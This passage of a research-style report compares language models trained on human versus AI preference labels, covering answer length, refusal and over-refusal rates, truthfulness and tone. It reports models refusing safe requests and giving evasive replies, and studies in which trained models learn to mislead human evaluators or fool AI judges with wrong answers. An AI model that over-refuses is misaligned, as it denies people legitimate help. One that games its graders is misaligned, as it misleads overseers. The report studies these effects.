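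Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred these policies to the base policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, about as often as they preferred policies trained with real reward models (58%, 58% and 63%). A policy's win rate with AI judges can therefore rise a lot even if it learns nothing from its labels except to write longer answers. But length didn't fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight base-policy answers gave longer outputs than the length-trained policy did, but these won only 48% of the time.

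### Models trained on their own judgments

Answers can keep getting longer when a model repeatedly learns from its own judgments. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on human-written examples. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five, and the researchers used DPO to train it on pairs of its best- and worst-scoring answers. They then repeated the process with the new model. Average answer length rose from 1,092 to 1,552 after the first round of DPO and to 2,552 after the second (they don't give the unit).

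The scoring instructions didn't call for long answers, but they did reward comprehensive ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, the models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that the extra length may have contributed to the increase.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up in which the model also judges its own judgments, added a setting that limits answer length when choosing training pairs. Without this setting, the models became too verbose.

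These experiments don't show that AI labels cause more growth than human labels, because neither had a version in which people judged the answers in every round. Answers grew about 2.3-fold in total in the self-rewarding experiment, and up to 2.5-fold in a single run of PPO on human labels in AlpacaFarm. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the length of answers from policies trained on human and AI labels under matched conditions. The recent evidence is about judges and reward models.

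### Ways to control for length

Researchers can control for length in the labeled pairs, during training, or at evaluation. Each choice changes what a comparison of human and AI labels measures.

A length penalty subtracts reward for longer answers. Singhal and colleagues tried one on all three datasets. On RLCD it cut the average answer from 94 to 72 tokens, but simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary PPO policy only 44% of the time. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward. In a comparison of label sources, a penalty hides some of the difference that the labels would have caused. A fixed penalty can also be unfair, because it affects the policy with the smaller reward scale more. Random errors in human labels shrink that scale, and so does averaging an AI judge's preferences over both answer orders. Singhal and colleagues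 avoided this problem by tying the penalty to how much the rewards varied.

Another option, which Singhal and colleagues tried, is to balance the pairs by dropping some until the preferred answer is longer about as often as it is shorter. On Stack, the resulting answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the base policy's, and simulated annotators preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. Balancing hardly helped on RLCD, where the reward model still gave higher scores to longer answers, and on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than chance.

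This kind of balancing breaks a matched comparison because which pairs are dropped depends on which answers the labeler preferred, so the human-labeled and AI-labeled sets would lose different pairs. Researchers could avoid that by keeping only pairs whose answers have similar lengths, since both labelers would then see the same pairs. But PRIMEAPE suggests that people and AI judges agree about length on such pairs, so the experiment would exclude the cases where their preferences differ most.

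Length-adjusted win rates, like those of Lee and colleagues, correct for length only in evaluation and leave training unchanged. Two widely used automatic tests of chat models, AlpacaEval and WildBench, make similar corrections because developers had learned to raise their scores by making models wordier. The adjustment helps show whether one label source produces better content at a given length, but it is the wrong measure of which model people would rather use, since one source may produce longer answers that people prefer. Maia Polo and colleagues make a related point about AI judges. If people and AI judges both value a feature, removing its effect from the judges' scores can widen the gap between those scores and people's.

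## Does the source of the labels change how often a model refuses?

The source of the labels can change how often a model refuses, but studies disagree about the direction. In experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI, models trained on human safety labels refused or dodged more than models trained with AI feedback. But training on votes from human visitors to Chatbot Arena made another model much less cautious. These differences seem to depend more on what developers asked labelers to reward, and which answers the labelers had to choose between, than on whether the labelers were human.

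### Harmless answers, refusals and over-refusals

Researchers measure caution in three ways. The harmless rate is the share of answers that raters judge harmless. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Over-refusal is the share of safe requests that it declines, usually because they resemble dangerous ones. For example, XSTest, a common test set for over-refusal, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

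A policy can get a high harmless rate by being evasive. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests and 100 safe ones that look dangerous. A policy that replies "I can't help with that" to everything has a harmless rate of 100% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Another policy refuses 90 of the harmful requests, helps with the other 10, and answers 95 of the safe ones. Its harmless rate across all 200 requests is 95%, but nearly everyone would rather use it.

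A model can also give a harmless answer without refusing. For example, a model asked how to install ransomware on someone's computer could explain what ransomware is and how to recover from an attack.

### The harmless rates in Google's study

In Lee and colleagues' test of harmless dialogue, the harmless rate was 88% for the AI-label policy, 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the base policy. The AI-label policy's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. After a correction for length, the rates were 91%, 78% and 64%, respectively. Lee and colleagues didn't count refusals, so the AI-label policy may have handled harmful requests better or may just have declined more of them.

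The length correction gives weak evidence that the trained policies did not become more harmless mainly by giving short refusals. It estimates how often each trained policy's answers would have been harmless at the base policy's average length, and it raised both policies' rates. If they had mostly succeeded by giving refusals much shorter than the base policy's answers, the correction should have lowered their rates. This check would not detect long, polite refusals, though.

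The AI judge's prompt doesn't settle the question either. The judge had to pick the more harmful of two answers, and the prompt included two worked examples. In one, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the less harmful answer avoids answering. In the other, a user wants to put ransomware on someone's PC, and the less harmful answer describes ransomware in general terms. The less harmful answer is evasive in one example and informative in the other, and the prompt has no instruction to prefer either kind.

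The human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had also compared answers by harm. If they and the AI judge were answering roughly the same question about the same pairs, differences in their instructions don't obviously explain a 12-point gap. The AI judge may have been more consistent. Even the reward model trained on human labels predicted only 72.1% of unseen human harm labels, and the one trained on AI labels predicted 69.7%. Random errors in the crowdworkers' choices would have shrunk the learned rewards and given the policy less reason to change. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

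### Evasive answers in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's earlier assistant, which learned both helpfulness and harmlessness from human labels, often refused to answer controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful requests. The instructions had asked only about harm, and a canned refusal is seldom judged harmful.

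To train the new assistant, Bai and colleagues replaced the human harmlessness labels with 182,831 AI labels and kept 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. For each pair of answers, the AI judge received one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. Under one principle, the judge had to pick the less harmful answer and choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. Bai and colleagues describe the resulting assistant as "virtually never evasive". Crowdworkers who talked to the models and compared their replies found it significantly more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels.

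The comparison favored the AI-label policy, partly because the researchers told crowdworkers in the final tests to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human harmlessness labels were collected before this instruction, so the human-label policy was trained on a different standard from the one used to test it. Its harmlessness score declined late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which the evaluators penalized.

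Reinforcement learning also started from a pretrained model for the human-label policy, but from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on revised answers for the AI-label policy. To produce these answers, an assistant replied to a harmful request, criticized its reply according to a principle, and revised it. The revised answers were rarely evasive. The same fine-tuned model wrote both answers in every pair that the AI judge compared, so the judge probably saw few evasive answers. Fine-tuning on the revised answers could therefore have contributed as much as the AI labels to the AI-label policy's willingness to engage.

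Bai and colleagues also had a model score the harmfulness of replies to 64 hand-picked prompts from 0 to 4. This scoring doesn't involve choosing between an evasive reply and an explanation. Both kinds of policy became less harmful by this score during training. Human labels did teach the model to avoid harm, but they also made it less useful, which the harm score doesn't measure.

### Human ratings against written rules

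In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI measured over-refusal directly. They started with a written policy on which requests a model should refuse and how. They broke the policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers used a weighted sum of those probabilities as a reward. During reinforcement learning, they added this reward to the score from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness.

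For the human baseline, annotators who had been doing similar work for months received the same safety prompts. They collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. A perfect refusal of a harmful request got a 7, a wordy refusal scored lower, and an answer with disallowed content got a 1. These ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's training data, and the rest concerned helpfulness.

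| Policy | Answers with disallowed content | Safe requests refused | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Helpfulness labels plus human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness labels plus model-graded rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Members of the research team produced the figures for disallowed content and safe requests by grading answers without knowing which policy had written them. The AI grader scored the answers to the 198 XSTest prompts.

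The policy trained on human safety labels was the safest and the most likely to refuse a harmless question. The policy trained with rules refused far fewer safe requests but produced more disallowed content. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the grader found disallowed content in 0.2% of answers from the human-label policy, 4.0% from the rule-trained policy, and 31% from a policy trained only for helpfulness.

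The human-label policy refused about 43 of the 283 safe requests that the researchers judged, and about 9 of the 198 that came from XSTest. The other 85 were WildChat messages that an automated filter had flagged as possibly unsafe, and they probably accounted for most of the refusals. This suggests that tests made of artificial questions can understate how often a policy refuses legitimate real requests, although the two counts come from different graders.

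The human-label policy in the table is the researchers' second attempt. Their first refused every safe request in the evaluation set and got a perfect safety score, because the preference pairs included too few refusals as bad answers to safe requests. Annotators had instructions to collect varied answers but no target for how often to include such refusals, and only about a third of safe requests had one. Across the safety data, good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one, and the reward model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by hand, replacing one weak answer to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

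An AI judge labeling the same pairs would have had the same problem, because no labeler can mark down refusals that the pairs don't contain. The rules avoided this problem because the grader scored each new answer during training and could penalize the policy whenever it refused a safe request. Mu and colleagues' comparison therefore varied how the feedback was delivered as well as whether the judgment came from humans or an AI.

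Side experiments with a smaller policy suggest that human labels and AI feedback can be combined, and that AI feedback can also cause over-refusal. Adding the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels cut refusals of safe requests from about 25% to 8%. With smaller models as graders, safety stayed roughly constant but over-refusal rose. The smallest grader judged 44% of the yes-or-no statements correctly, and the largest judged 94% correctly. A weak grader apparently rewards refusals in general because it can't reliably identify when a refusal is appropriate.

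### Human labels that make models less cautious

Training on human preference labels doesn't always make a model more cautious. In the clearest example, Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes lowered a model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The 2023 votes lowered the score to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

This score combines XSTest with ToxiGen, a test for toxic text about groups of people, so it isn't a refusal rate. The model may have written more toxic text, handled refusals worse, or both. Ivison and colleagues think Arena's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. The volunteers may also have disliked refusals, since they choose their own questions and have little reason to vote for a model that refuses their request.

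Other human labels had no such effect. The model's safety score was 93.1 after training on HH-RLHF and 92.5 after HelpSteer. Arena and HH-RLHF were both labeled by people, yet they led to scores 35 points apart. AlpacaFarm's human labels led to a score of 90.7 and its GPT-4 labels to 89.5. Whether people or GPT-4 labeled the data mattered much less there than which people labeled it in the other two datasets, though Arena and HH-RLHF also have very different prompts.

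AI labels can reduce refusals as well. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained one-billion-parameter models with DPO on the AI-labeled UltraFeedback pairs. One model's average refusal rate on three sets of harmful requests was about 89.5% after fine-tuning and fell by 32.2 percentage points during DPO. The labels mostly concern helpfulness, and the training didn't target safety.

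Refusal also fell when training used no preference labels. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the same fine-tuned model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers, and its refusal rate fell by 16.9 points. Some loss of caution may therefore be a side effect of further training, regardless of the labels. To attribute a drop in refusals to one kind of labeler, a study needs a matched run with the other kind.

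A model's pretraining also affects how often it refuses after DPO. Lu and colleagues trained a copy of the model on 500 million tokens of text about safety, instead of ordinary web text, at the end of pretraining. After identical fine-tuning, the copy refused harmful requests about as often as the first model, but its refusal rate fell by 24.0 points during DPO, compared with 32.2 for the first model. A version with about 80 times as much pretraining before that last stretch still refused roughly 85% of harmful requests after DPO, compared with about 57% for the first model, and the choice of final text no longer made a clear difference. This may partly explain why Ivison and colleagues' larger model kept a safety score of about 92 after training on UltraFeedback, although they measured something different.

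### One AI labeler, two procedures

A controlled test from October 2026 shows how much the labeling procedure can matter when the labeler stays the same. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B label pairs of answers in two ways, neither of which involved human labels.

In the rule-based procedure, the model filled in a form about the prompt and each answer, recording details such as the topic, whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight fixed rules turned the form into a verdict, such as "justified refusal" or "harmful compliance", and a fixed ranking of verdicts decided which answer won. In the other procedure, the model acted as an ordinary judge, reading short descriptions of the same rules and giving each answer a verdict itself. The same ranking then turned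 the verdicts into labels.

The two procedures agreed on 350 of 443 pairs and gave opposite labels on the other 93. Lyu and Rahmani then used DPO to train a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on each set of labels, with five random seeds per set, and compared runs with the same seed. They tested the models on OR-Bench, which has a set of 1,319 safe prompts that look unsafe and a set of 655 toxic prompts.

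Models trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6% of the safe prompts, compared with 40.5% for models trained on rule-made labels. This gap was very consistent across seeds, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 5.5 points. On toxic prompts, models trained on the judge's labels refused 84.8% and those trained on rule-made labels refused 85.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

This comparison doesn't show that rules are better than judges in general. All 443 pairs came from a selection made for the rule-based procedure, and Lyu and Rahmani designed the comparison after seeing results from their main experiment. They detected refusals by looking for set phrases near the start of each answer, which doesn't show whether the other answers were useful. About 71% of the rule-based group's answers to the safe prompts and 66% of the judge group's hit the 200-token limit, so many were incomplete.

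Lyu and Rahmani also compared the form-filling with annotations by six people on 200 prompts. Llama failed to return a usable form for eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and wrote a refusal or a supportive message instead. An AI labeler's caution can therefore leave labels missing on the topics where developers most need them.

Llama's other errors could make refusals either more or less common. It marked 43 prompts as requesting step-by-step instructions where the human annotators found no such request, and it marked every such request that they found. Under the rules, a request like this on a sensitive topic justifies refusing. Llama also marked 36 prompts as having an educational purpose where the annotators didn't, and the rules treat that purpose as a reason to answer unless the user is asking for a method. If people had filled in the forms, the same rules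 would probably have produced different labels, but Lyu and Rahmani didn't train a model that way.

### How much do the instructions explain?

The instructions given to labelers explain much of why human labels sometimes produce overly cautious models and sometimes models that are too willing to comply. Crowdworkers who were asked only which answer was less harmful rewarded evasive answers, while Arena visitors, who could vote for whatever they liked, seem to have rewarded direct ones. Detailed instructions help, but labelers fill any gaps with their own habits. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators judging answers to self-harm requests preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

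The text of the answers also affects how often a model refuses, separately from the labels. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of using DPO to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests, both with refusals as the preferred answers. When people wrote the refusals, the model's refusal rate became inflated and it lost other abilities. Neither problem appeared when the model was prompted to write its own refusals. The report's explanation is that the human-written refusals were very improbable under the model, so DPO had to change it more to make it produce them.

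In Google's study, the harmless rate of the policy trained on AI labels was 12 points higher than that of the policy trained on human labels. Differences in instructions or in the answers compared don't readily explain this gap, because the human and AI labelers compared the same pairs and both judged harm. An AI judge may apply a standard more consistently than a crowd of people does, so a model trained on its labels would learn more effectively whatever the standard rewards, including refusal. None of these experiments fully tested this explanation. A full test would give people and an AI judge the same written policy, have them label the same pairs (including many refusals of safe requests), train the same base policy on each set of labels, and count over-refusals as well as harmful answers.

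## Which kind of model is more accurate and truthful?

In the closest comparisons available, models trained on human labels and on AI labels were about equally accurate. Larger gaps appear when labelers check individual facts, but those experiments also changed things other than the labeler. The answer also depends on the kind of accuracy. Researchers test general knowledge, resistance to common falsehoods and faithfulness to a source separately, because a model can know a great deal and still repeat popular myths, and a summary can make true statements that aren't in its source.

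### Knowledge barely changes

The usual test of knowledge is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from law to physics. When Ivison and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AlpacaFarm's human labels and another on its GPT-4 labels, both scored 55.3, compared with 55.4 for the base policy. Across all 14 of their preference datasets, scores ranged only from 54.7 to 55.7.

A likely reason is that labels mostly teach a model to choose among answers it could already give. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this in 814 runs that trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The model earned 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering was the better choice only if the model expected the grader to accept its answer more than half the time.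 The graders included an answer key, several small AI judges and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. On new questions, even training with the graders that knew the answers corrected only about one in a hundred of the model's answers.

The grader had much more effect on whether the model answered at all. After training with a lenient judge, Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. A strict judge caused the opposite problem. It rejected 11 of the model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and the trained model then said "I don't know" for 98% of the other such capitals it had known. The model hadn't forgotten most of them, because it got 94% of the refused capitals right when the words "I don't know" were blocked.

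None of these runs used human labels, but the problem can also occur without an AI judge. On one dataset, answers were graded only by matching them against short reference answers, which marked more than a third of the correct ones as wrong. After training on these labels, Llama declined to answer 70% of new questions. Human labelers who wrongly doubted correct answers would probably have a similar effect.

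### Resistance to common falsehoods

TruthfulQA has about 800 questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The model that Ivison and colleagues trained on AlpacaFarm's human labels scored 56.1, and the one they trained on GPT-4 labels scored 57.7. The base policy scored 56.6. The 1.6-point gap between the trained models is about 13 questions, and the GPT-4 set had twice as many preference pairs, so this is weak evidence that AI labels produce more truthful models.

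Scores varied far more across datasets. To compare DPO with PPO, Ivison and colleagues also cut the larger datasets down to 60,908 pairs, which shows how much of each score came from size. (Chatbot Arena has only about 20,000 pairs, so they left it whole.)

| Dataset | Source of labels | DPO, all pairs | DPO, at most 60,908 pairs | PPO, at most 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (separate scores) | AI | 69.3 | 69.3 | 71.5 |
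| Nectar | AI | 68.2 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| StackExchange | Upvotes | 67.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 65.6 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Website visitors | 58.5 | 58.5 | 55.8 |

Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes, which appear only in the full DPO comparison, gave 56.7.

Models trained on the two AI-labeled sets score highest in the first column, but only UltraFeedback's lead is robust. Nectar beat HH-RLHF by 8.1 points under DPO with equal numbers of pairs, and by 2.1 points under PPO. StackExchange's score fell 11 points when the dataset was made smaller, so its high score seems to have come from having 500,000 pairs.

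Since knowledge scores hardly moved, a gain of up to 15 points on TruthfulQA probably reflects how a model answers more than what it knows. A model can do better by learning to question a loaded premise or add a caveat, without learning new facts. Labelers' instructions may matter too. Anthropic's crowdworkers were told to favor the more informative and honest answer in helpful conversations, while Arena's visitors voted for whatever they liked. Training on the Arena votes left the model close to where it started. On UltraFeedback, labels from GPT-4's single overall score gave 67.6 instead of 69.3.

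### Faithfulness to a source

In Lee and colleagues' study, the human-label policy sometimes invented details where the AI-label policy didn't. For example, one of its summaries gave the poster's age as 20, which the Reddit post neither stated nor implied.

Their blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference, but it was too small to settle the matter. If one policy invented a detail in 10% of its summaries and the other in 5%, 70 posts would yield about seven faulty summaries from the first and three or four from the second, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The researchers' impression may be right, but it is based on only a few examples, and they called for more systematic analysis.

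Some evidence also suggests that people penalize citation errors more than AI judges do. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 169 pairs of answers to scientific questions, which annotators with or working toward PhDs had compared. In some answers, the numbered citations in the text didn't match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatched citations, relative to the other answer, was associated with a 10.1-point drop in the chance that annotators chose the answer. Four open-weight AI judges (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork) showed no comparable penalty.

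The judges did notice some problems with citations, though. When the researchers changed publication years or scrambled the words of titles in one answer's reference list, all four judges liked that answer less, by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles lowered their preference by only 2 to 4 points. A wrong address is hard to spot without opening the link, which only the human annotators could do.

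These are correlations from a small sample, and Hou and colleagues did not train any policies on the labels. If the pattern held in training, human labels would reward consistent citations more than AI labels would. Giving the judge access to the sources might remove the difference.

### Labels that target facts

Ordinary preference labels reward accuracy only when the labeler notices it and cares about it more than the answers' other qualities. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that the preferred answer in a pair isn't always the factual one, whether people or an automatic system chose it, by modifying DPO to use an extra label for whether an answer is factual. *FLAME* (2024) reports that training on preferences for instruction following encourages long, detailed answers, which can make a model less factual. Training only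 for factuality can make a model worse at following instructions.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) created factuality labels without human labelers. A small Llama model wrote several biographies of each of 296 well-known people and several answers to each of 900 medical questions, and GPT-3.5 split each text into single claims. The paper then used two methods to label which text in a pair was preferred. In the first, another model checked each claim against Wikipedia, and the text with the larger share of supported claims was preferred. The second method used no reference. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered it 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed measured the model's confidence in the claim. The text with the higher average confidence was preferred.

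Llama 2 7B was trained on each set of labels with DPO and compared with Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on human preference labels. The models were tested on questions about people and medical conditions that were not in the training data.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Biography facts correct | Medical facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
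| Fine-tuned, no preference labels | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Chat (human preference labels) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| Labels from Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| Labels from model confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

The chat model wrote more correct facts per biography than any other model, but also more wrong ones. Training on labels made by checking facts against Wikipedia removed about two thirds of the errors and kept most of the correct facts.

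This is a poor test of human against AI labels. Meta's labels covered all kinds of requests, whereas Tian and colleagues trained on the same two tasks that they tested. The same automatic checker also produced one set of training labels and scored the results, so the model could have learned to score well on the checker without becoming more accurate. For the Llama 1 version, people also compared the texts with Wikipedia. They found 58% of the fine-tuned model's biographical facts correct, and 85% after training with the Wikipedia-based labels. The automatic checker had given 67% and 92%, which suggests that the gains were mostly real.

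The share of a model's claims that are correct can also rise because the model says less, so this score alone can make a terse model look better informed than it is. The confidence-trained model made far fewer errors in biographies, but it stated slightly fewer correct facts than the model with no preference training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that more factual answers tend to be shorter, so DPO training makes answers much shorter.

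### Human corrections and AI feedback on image descriptions

The most striking result in favor of AI feedback comes from models that describe pictures. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA 1.5 7B and measured how many of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. Before preference training, 54.5% did. The rate fell to 28.5% when the model was trained on RLHF-V, a dataset in which people had corrected the errors in models' descriptions, and to 10.1% when it was trained instead on AI feedback for the same images and prompts.

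For the AI feedback, the model being trained wrote several descriptions of each picture, and a language model split them into separate claims. A larger image model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, then answered a yes-or-no question about each claim, such as whether the clock reads around 11:20. The description with fewer rejected claims was labeled as preferred.

A third run shows that the labeler isn't the main reason for the gap. Yu and colleagues kept their AI-feedback setup but replaced the preferred descriptions with human-annotated ones. They say this made the feedback more precise and the preferred descriptions better, yet the rate rose from 10.1% to 25.7%, almost as high as with the human-corrected dataset. They suspect that the model learned superficial differences between its own writing and the human-edited text instead of what the descriptions got wrong about the picture. They also note that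 the RLHF-V descriptions came from a few other models, whose mistakes didn't much resemble LLaVA's. So the experiment mostly supports training a model on pairs of its own answers. A fair test of the labeler would have people check the claims in those same pairs.

How the AI labeler judged the descriptions made an even bigger difference. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues asked it for one overall score per description instead of checking each claim. Human evaluators agreed with 66.7% of the overall-score labels, compared with 96.7% of the claim-by-claim labels. The model trained on overall scores invented objects in 53.1% of its descriptions, compared with 20.6% for the model trained on claim-by-claim labels and 37.9% for one trained on labels from GPT-4V, a stronger commercial model.

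### Answers that only look right

Labelers can judge a response only by the errors and merits they can see, so a policy could learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. Experiments have tested this with both human and AI labelers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The reward model was trained on either Chatbot Arena votes or human judgments of similar arguments. The second task was programming. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for it, so they imitated evaluators' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

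People then judged the outputs, with three minutes per question and ten per program. Training raised their approval by 9.4 points with the Arena reward, 6.0 with the task-specific one and 14.3 on programming, while correctness barely improved. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators became much more likely to accept the wrong answer:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
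|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less.

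The size of these effects is in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the table above isn't a reliable measure of what ordinary training on human labels does.

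The nearest equivalent with an AI judge is *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Qwen3 models answered school math problems, judged their own answers without seeing the solutions, and were then trained with DPO toward the answers they had accepted. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Using DPO to reward correct answers raised accuracy by about three points and didn't inflate the judge's acceptance rate. Wrong answers also got past judges from other model families. Even a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it passed 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training.

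Accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem. This matters a great deal, as a short calculation shows. If a is the share of correct answers, the judge's acceptance rate is at most a plus the share of wrong answers it accepts:

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a \;\le\; (1-a)\times P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}) \;\le\; 1-a$$

If a model is right 20% of the time, a judge can overrate it by at most 80 points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. When the model could reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time and the gap after training was only about 9 points. On TruthfulQA, where the model started at 89%, the judge didn't overrate it. Today's strong models get most school math right, so a judge has little room to overrate them there, but it could still overrate them by a lot on tasks they mostly get wrong.

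In both studies, approval rose but accuracy didn't, and rewarding true correctness largely avoided the problem. The studies can't show whether people or AI judges are easier to fool, because they used different tasks and each trained models with only one kind of labeler. Zhou also didn't test whether the answers that fooled the judges would fool people.

The best fix for the AI judge was to make it commit to its own solution before using the answer it was judging. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1%, and stayed near zero when Zhou used this judge for training. The method only works on problems the judge can solve, and this judge could solve about 93% of the ones the policy got wrong.

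## Do the tone and variety of answers differ?

Human and AI judges prefer much the same tone, although AI judges seem to put slightly more weight on formatting and formal language. Most of the evidence comes from the labels rather than from trained models. Preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied. A single AI judge could plausibly reduce that variety more than a large group of people would, but the evidence for that is indirect.

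### Warmth, politeness and confidence

In one large dataset, human raters showed almost no preference for cheerful or polite wording. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, scored the answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF for sentiment and counted their politeness markers. On a scale from −1 to 1, being the preferred answer had a correlation of about 0.017 with sentiment and about −0.007 with politeness. Preferred answers were therefore only about 0.03 standard deviations more positive than rejected ones.

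These figures probably understate the effect of tone because they pool answers from many conversations, and sentiment depends heavily on the subject. An answer about a bereavement will score lower than one about a birthday cake, whether or not the labeler preferred it. The automatic measures also look crude. The refusal detector flagged about 72% of both preferred and rejected answers, which is implausibly high for a dataset full of ordinary requests.

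A sentiment score also doesn't measure what an answer is friendly about. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user says getting drunk makes them feel better. In one answer, the assistant says it's glad they are enjoying it and asks how they feel when they don't drink. In the other, it suggests deep breaths or mindfulness. Both answers are warm, and the labeler preferred the one that didn't simply approve.

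*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared answers in pairs, which avoids the problem of differing subjects. An AI annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked which answer in each pair showed more of a trait. The trait's "strength" works out to the share of all pairs in which the labeler preferred the answer with more of the trait, minus the share in which the labeler preferred the one with less. Among 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, making confident statements had a strength of 0.10, and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty had −0.05. Raters in PRISM also rewarded confidence, but they liked more polite and less casual language than Arena's visitors did.

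The same study directly compares people with an AI judge. In a dataset called MultiPref, two human experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labeled each of about 10,000 pairs.

| Trait | Human experts | Human non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.17 | 0.21 |
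| More formal language | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 |

All the groups leaned the same way, and GPT-4 Turbo leaned furthest. Apart from conciseness, which is the opposite of verbosity, the groups differed most on these traits. On everything else tested, including enthusiasm and complimenting the user, they were within about 0.06 of each other.

Random human errors don't fully explain the pattern. If people had the same tastes as the AI judge but made more mistakes, their strengths would be smaller by the same proportion on every trait. GPT-4 Turbo's strength was almost the same as the non-experts' on verbosity, but about a third higher on formal language. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules of thumb than people do. Part of the gap could also come from the measurement, because Gemini decided which answers were more formal, and two AI models may agree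 about formality more than either agrees with a person.

### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

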